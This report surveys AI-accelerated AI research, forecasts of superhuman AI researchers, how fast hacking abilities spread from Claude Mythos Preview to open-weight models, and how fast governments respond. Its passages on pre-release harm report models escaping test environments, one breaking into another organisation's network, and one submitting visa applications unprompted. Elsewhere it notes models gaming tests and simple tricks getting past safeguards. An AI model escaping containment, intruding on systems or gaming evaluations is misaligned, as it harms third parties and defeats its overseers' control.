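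He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "still could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Testing researchers and models directly

Controlled experiments would be better evidence than polls or counts of code, but they have become hard to run. In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up to its trial of software developers, comparing work with and without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trust the follow-up's results. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may be the ones AI helps most. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they couldn't reliably time people who ran several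 agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

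The result shows that a newer model can save researchers a lot of time on a well-defined problem. It comes from a single task that a computer can score, and it doesn't measure the ability to choose which problem to work on. If labour and experiments matter equally, a 1.8-fold gain in labour across all research would raise total effort by only about a third.

METR has also tested how much research the models can do themselves. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. In a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

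By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance in a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR's later assessment of Anthropic includes an early version of the model among the unreleased models that are evidence for a steeper slope.

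Together, these tests suggest that AI now contributes a great deal to research but can't replace researchers. METR reports the same from inside Anthropic, where AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

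The best-known scenario built on this loop is *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose that year because they considered it the most likely one for AGI, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, uses several milestones in its forecasts:

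- An Automated Coder is good enough at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

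In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The speed-up of AI research was one of the measures that lagged.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to estimate the date from how much AI speeds up programmers, since nobody knows which time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, but their forecasts changed little (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

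METR's assessment changed the forecasts a great deal. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The November update put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

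They calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that level five months later. The table gives the dates their main methods produce for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
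| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and both describe the same company. The full model also did badly, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why and reached no firm conclusion, which is a reason to doubt the model's next predictions.

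### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the reason. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. At both companies, progress looked roughly linear before and after the change. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

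This explanation fits the data well, as well as METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025. It would also account for the lower estimate of 1.4 when METR includes all developers. Its weak point is timing, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the change of pace. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training much later.

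Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but thinks METR overestimates how much. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses the formula for research effort above, with a weight of 0.55 for labour. Doubling research output then takes 3.5 times as much labour if this computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if it doubles too. On this account, AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

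If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's evidence against a compute bottleneck is weaker, because the extra labour may have paid off only thanks to the extra experiments. Governments could then also slow the loop by restricting the computing power that companies use for research. But AI would still be part of the cause if Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made experiments more productive.

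More fundamentally, faster progress on benchmarks may not mean faster progress at real work. Naam finds that models' time horizons are far shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks, and are also growing more slowly. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete rose much less than *AI 2027* or extrapolated time-horizon trends would predict. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of other companies, so the finding casts more doubt on forecasts that extrapolate time horizons than on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

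Models could take over all the coding and still leave people to decide which experiments are worth running. Human judgment would then limit the pace of research, much as the weakest ability limits an agent. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models for because success is slow to confirm. The forecasters account for this, but they assume that research judgment will keep improving at its recent rate.

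These doubts change the forecasts considerably. The table shows how much of the speed-up would be due to AI under different assumptions, based on the earlier logarithmic calculation.

| Total speed-up | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the last two rows would not be very surprising. Only the first row supports the claim that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR saw evidence that favours the first row, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but the public evidence is compatible with all four rows.

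If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the present pace in 2027, but if the feedback loop is strong, the pace should keep increasing, even without faster growth in computing power. The difference might not be visible on a chart until several more models are released. Estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks could help settle the question sooner, but Anthropic redacted both.

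## From a finished model to wide use: where warning time is gained and lost

Much of the research speed-up at Anthropic comes from models that nobody outside the company can use, so the public sees a new ability some time after it exists. Testers first find the ability in an unreleased model, and the developer then offers it to selected users and later, perhaps, to everyone. An open-weight model eventually matches it, and wide use may take much longer. As more people learn of the ability, there are fewer ways to contain it.

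### Claude Mythos Preview, stage by stage

The best-documented case is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April. Over the previous several weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of security flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

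| Stage | Date in 2026 | Who knew | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability exists in an unreleased model | March at the latest | Anthropic | Anthropic could delay or restrict the model |
| Partners try the model in private | Weeks before 7 April | Anthropic and its partners | Partners could look for flaws and fix them quietly |
| Restricted release | 7 April | Everyone | About 50 organisations could use the model for defence, and others could prepare |
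| Rival closed models catch up | April to June | Everyone | Each company could still block requests and ban users |
| An open-weight model comes close | August | Everyone | Defenders could fix flaws, but nobody could withdraw the model |

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. For many of the flaws not yet fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

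Rivals caught up sooner than outsiders expected. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, repeated reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. Yet in April, the same month as Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever measured. By late June, OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models, so their estimates of how far behind it is are little more than guesses.

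The closed companies never gave everyone full access to this ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access, with fewer automatic blocks than ordinary customers face.

By contrast, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published the weights in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains from a finding that open models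 are riskier. But Lambert, who is far more sympathetic to open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached the level that had caused the alarm in April (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

Publishing a model's weights ends most forms of control over it. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse and stop it. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users of open-weight models can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines, and that the developer can't take the model back.

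### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop a capability from spreading altogether would fail or require very intrusive controls, and that governments should use the buffer to prepare.

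The buffer exists because a given level of capability is expensive to reach at first and then becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how better chips and training methods let more developers afford the old level of performance and let the richest reach a new one. The richest will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and their governments some time before others follow.

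If costs fall at a steady rate, the wait for a developer with a smaller budget is:

years to wait = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with $10 million can afford to train an equivalent model after 2.1 years, and one with $1 million after 4.2 years. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so the delay ends for everyone as soon as one wealthy developer matches the capability and publishes the weights. The length of the delay therefore depends on a few companies' decisions as well as on costs.

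Running costs can fall quickly too. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later, on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker who can check results and retry could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with the same overall score. The table lists results for some major releases, from oldest to newest.

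| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

By 3 December, the lag of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is about three months overall, and it rises and falls with each release. Companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case more time has passed since the ability first existed.

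The measured lag of open-weight models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, measured on the ECI. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight developers may be training more closely to the public tests. If so, Raschka's figure of three months is too short for abilities that those tests don't cover.

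In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but well behind the strongest closed US models.

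The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stopped making progress, and overall it got no further than Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. A follower can match the leader on individual skills and still fail to combine them, as one would expect if the chance of finishing is the product of the success rates at each step. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results don't show that any of the models could break into a well-guarded company.

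Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compare models on a version of the ECI built from security tests. In October, they rated GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap is measured from the date of the study, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If it is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the match is with those of January or February, which would make GLM-5.3 somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

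If GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview, the public had about four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent. If it didn't, an equivalent arrived at the latest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it equals Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. The public therefore had between four and seven months. The hypothetical agency that needs five months could have been anywhere from a month late to two months early.

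Forecasts made in the spring were roughly right or slightly too long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An institution that planned for nine months, the middle of that range, would not have been ready in time.

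### What a jump does to the lag

A jump and a faster pace both shorten the warning before the first model gains an ability. But a jump can lengthen the time open-weight models then take to catch up, while a faster pace can shorten it. Suppose open-weight models trail by 8 points and gain 15 points a year, so they are 6.4 months behind. If one closed model jumps ahead by another 4 points, open-weight models have 12 points to cover, which takes 9.6 months. If everyone's pace doubles and the gap stays at 8 points, the lag falls to 3.2 months. The longer lag after a jump could make up for some of the warning defenders lost before it.

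Followers have copied jumps in capability quickly. DeepSeek-R1 brought reasoning models to open weights 130 days after OpenAI released its preview of o1 in September 2024. In July 2026, AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps in hacking ability. By December it found that they had, and that their lag had stayed roughly the same. Once the first company shows that a method works, others can look for it with much less risk of wasting their money.

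### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a large head start, but a flaw remains dangerous until the software's users install a fix, and nobody knows how many similar flaws are left.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Open-source projects usually change their public code some time before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the change may be able to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack for each for about $1,000. Every published fix therefore starts a second, much shorter race between attackers and the software makers delivering the update. Software makers can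 help by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, however fast AI improves.

The damage so far is hard to judge. In early autumn, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, warnings of disaster were a testable prediction, and little had happened. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, followed. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous and thought "fine" was too mild a word for a costly period of repair.

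October's events fit both sides of this dispute, because disclosures would rise if either attackers or defenders were finding more flaws. Lambert reads reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. The disruption had mostly hit companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept running. That is good evidence against the most extreme predictions about the first months, but weaker evidence about later months, since intruders often stay hidden and the models keep improving.

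Holding a model back also becomes less useful as others catch up. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from adversaries. The restricted release still gave its partners several months to repair some of the most widely used software in the world.

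### The case that wide use comes slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that what a model can do matters less than how people come to use it. Developers have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change the way they work, and each of these steps can only go so fast. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners rebuilt them around the new source of power. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users want proof of reliability and regulators may require it.

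Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have years to deal with effects that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses, even when the models improve in months. The MIT study's finding of gradual progress on office tasks is consistent with their view.

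History gives this view some support. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) observes that societies eventually learned to govern every earlier technological revolution, though this took decades with the printing press. Eventual success is little help to an agency with only four months to act. Makrehchi also warns that AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and large plants.

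Physical experiments set another limit. A new drug or material has to work outside the computer, and cells don't grow faster because a more intelligent system designed the test. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through ideas, only some of which are productive. Intelligence is the chance that a researcher recognises the best idea instead of picking one at random. If the more intelligent researcher has chance a, the other has chance b, and a share r of the ideas are productive, then:

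speed-up = (a + (1 − a) × r) ÷ (b + (1 − b) × r)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the better researcher is 1.7 times as fast when half of the ideas are productive and 4.8 times as fast when a tenth are. The speed-up never exceeds a ÷ b, which is 9 here, however rare productive ideas become. Each test takes the same time for both researchers. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit and 902 when a test took 100.

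The fixed time per test is an assumption of the model. Real laboratories can run many experiments at once or replace some with computer simulations, so the results don't show how long any particular discovery would take. They do explain why a biological weapon that requires new research might leave more time than a hacking tool. Luuk accepts that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work, and suggests slowing such work by adding steps that need outside approval. In the simulations, these steps cut the better researcher's advantage in digital work from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

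### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption gives little protection against harm that one person can cause. If each user has a small chance q of attempting serious misuse, then among n users:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q, the chance that a given user makes an attempt, is one in a million. With a thousand vetted users, the chance of at least one attempt is 0.1%. With a million users it is 63%, and with ten million an attempt is almost certain. A million people are only about 0.01% of the world's population, so by economic measures the technology would have barely begun to spread.

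Lambert points out that finding a flaw is one step among several in an attack, and that an attacker with a flaw in a browser still has to get victims to visit a hostile page. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should therefore lie outside the model, in places such as email filters and software updates. This is sensible advice and agrees with Toner's. But those defences have to spread through the same slow organisations as any other technology, which can favour the attacker. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on machines that treat patients.

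In computer security, the time for governance to prepare for a lone attacker therefore ends when a capable model becomes available without effective safeguards, which in this case was August. Calculations of governance time should use that date instead of the date of wide use.

### Harm before release

Some effects come even earlier, before the developer releases the model. The developer can use it for AI research at once, without having to win customers or retrain a workforce, so the feedback loop starts before the public has heard of the model. METR's weeks at Anthropic gave outsiders a rare look at this stage.

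Testing can also go wrong. CFR recounts that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos broke out of its closed environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a more serious incident in July, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has reason to stress the danger, but its account of the incident doesn't depend on its wider forecasts. The organisation whose network was broken into had no adaptation buffer. Only the people running the test could have prevented the break-in, and a rule that applies from the day of release would have come too late.

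## How long institutions take to respond

Open-weight models matched Claude Mythos Preview between four and seven months after Anthropic announced it. Whether a government can act in that time depends on its response time, the period between a warning and a measure taking effect. Response times have ranged from one day to several years, depending heavily on what an institution had already prepared.

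### The parts of response time

Response time covers six kinds of work. The table shows how the hypothetical agency from the first section, which needs five months to respond, might divide that time if it finishes each kind of work before starting the next.

| Part | Work involved | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone runs the right test, or reports an incident | 2 |
| Agreeing on the evidence | Officials, experts and companies settle whether the danger is real | 4 |
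| Drafting | Staff write a measure and consult the people it affects | 4 |
| Adopting | Those with the power to decide vote or sign, after any required notice | 5 |
| Building staff and tests | The agency hires people and sets standards for compliance | 5 |
| Enforcing | The agency checks compliance and acts on the first violations | 2 |

The numbers of weeks are invented, and in practice some of the work overlaps. Official records usually give dates only for a law's drafting and adoption, so published figures tend to leave out the time before anyone proposed the law and the time after adoption before anyone could enforce it.

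### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call law's tendency to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an editor of the 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, gives two causes. Many laws assume that technology is static, so they become outdated as it changes. Legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower at updating them. If Marchant is right, the gap can widen even when technology advances at a constant pace.

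In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

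An institution that could act instantly would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma, because it would have to act before it understood the harm. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong.

The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is much the same problem under time pressure. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. For example, there are many documented cases of criminals using AI for scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until the model is in use. These problems lengthen the first two parts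 of response time, which faster voting in a legislature cannot shorten.

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach avoids the delay of waiting for evidence, although some of the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary. It also fits Collingridge's advice, since a company can easily loosen a safeguard later. But Bengio and colleagues add that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

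### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case of a slow response. The table combines dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | 20 |
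| 9 December 2023 | The Council and the European Parliament reach a deal | 32 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | 37 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
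| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products apply | 87 |

These dates partly overstate and partly understate how quickly the EU responded to large language models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council agreed its position, and lawmakers worked out most of those duties in the negotiations that followed. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the duties took 32 months to apply and 44 months to become enforceable. The long procedure had one advantage, since a law rushed through in 2021 would have needed amending almost at once.

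For the year between those last two dates, developers had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that they already had to notify the Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its risks. Most of them had signed a code of practice on how to comply. The year was therefore of some use, but the public had little protection against a company that chose to ignore the law.

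The last two rows show postponed dates for the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The original Act would have applied the two sets of rules in August 2026 and August 2027. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to let companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. Lawmakers had passed the Act two years earlier, but turning its general requirements into checks that a company could pass or fail had taken longer than they allowed for.

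The EU made this change in just over eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

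Postponing a rule is easier than writing one, and everyone involved could see the deadline coming. But the amendment also included a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Council and Parliament added the ban during the negotiations, and it applied from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal. The EU can evidently act this quickly when a ban is narrow and few people oppose it.

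### Faster measures in the United States

California needed two attempts to pass a law on the most capable AI models. In February 2024, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill called SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The experts published their advice in June, Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 took about 12 months from introduction to taking effect, but the whole process took almost 23. Much of the extra time was spent on disagreement about what the evidence justified.

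Presidents can respond faster than legislatures because they can issue executive orders without a legislature's consent. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT came out. Nine months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed on schedule all the actions due within 270 days. But a new president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a law requires the legislature. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

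Trump's own measures have been quick and voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order he issued about two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The order lets companies give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but it gives the government no power to block a release.

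On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). At the unveiling, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

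The Accord originally had no deadlines. Trump announced a task force on AI five days later, and on 3 December it agreed dates with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
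- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

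The two deadlines fall 93 and 124 days after the signing, so the Accord looks fast enough for an institution with five months to respond. It is that fast because it leaves out parts of the work. It required no new law and sets no penalty for missing a date. Stan points out that the companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. The response looks slower if one counts from the warning, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The minimum standards are due almost ten months after that announcement, and Moonshot's open-weight equivalent arrived after seven. The Accord covers more than hacking, so this is only a rough measure of how quickly the government responded to Mythos Preview.

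### Do crises speed up institutions?

Governments have moved much faster in emergencies. The US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund within 18 days of the collapse. In March 2020, Congress and the president enacted about $2 trillion in aid 16 days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic. US regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

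Crisis sped up decisions in the quickest of these responses, but they also relied on existing legal powers and earlier research. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG under a law from 1932, and the vaccine regulators used emergency powers that Congress had strengthened in 2004. Years of research on related coronaviruses had also given the vaccine developers a head start.

These response times are also measured from the disaster itself. Investors had been avoiding US mortgage securities since August 2007, and measured from that early warning, Congress took nearly 14 months to create the rescue fund. A government that waits for a new capability to do damage has used up its time for governance before it starts, however quickly it then acts. Waiting may be acceptable if the first disaster is small or money can repair the damage, but it would be a terrible way to prepare for an engineered pandemic.

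Minor incidents can bring a response forward with much less harm. In October 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action. Nine days after Trump announced it, the task force was telling companies to report and fix any such behaviour immediately. It is also building a system intended to warn the government early of hacks, security breaches and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

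A reporting system mainly shortens the time it takes to notice a problem. The rest of the response was slower. On 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks and didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The incident led to an instruction within days, but an instruction is easier to agree on than a binding rule.

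### How far AI moves while a law is made

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much AI can change while an institution responds. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. In that time, time horizons would double 5.6 times at the 2019 to 2025 pace of one doubling every 7 months, and 10.8 times at the faster late-2026 pace of one every 3.6 months.

| Response | Months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
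|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 47-fold | 1,800-fold |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| EU amendment, proposal to entry into force | 8.3 | 2.3-fold | 4.9-fold |
| White House Accord, signing to minimum standards | 4.1 | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| US bank rescue fund, Lehman's collapse to law | 0.6 | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth, so the last two columns are far apart for slow responses and almost equal for fast ones. At the faster pace, the EU would have to pass a similar law in 20 months to keep the growth at 47-fold.

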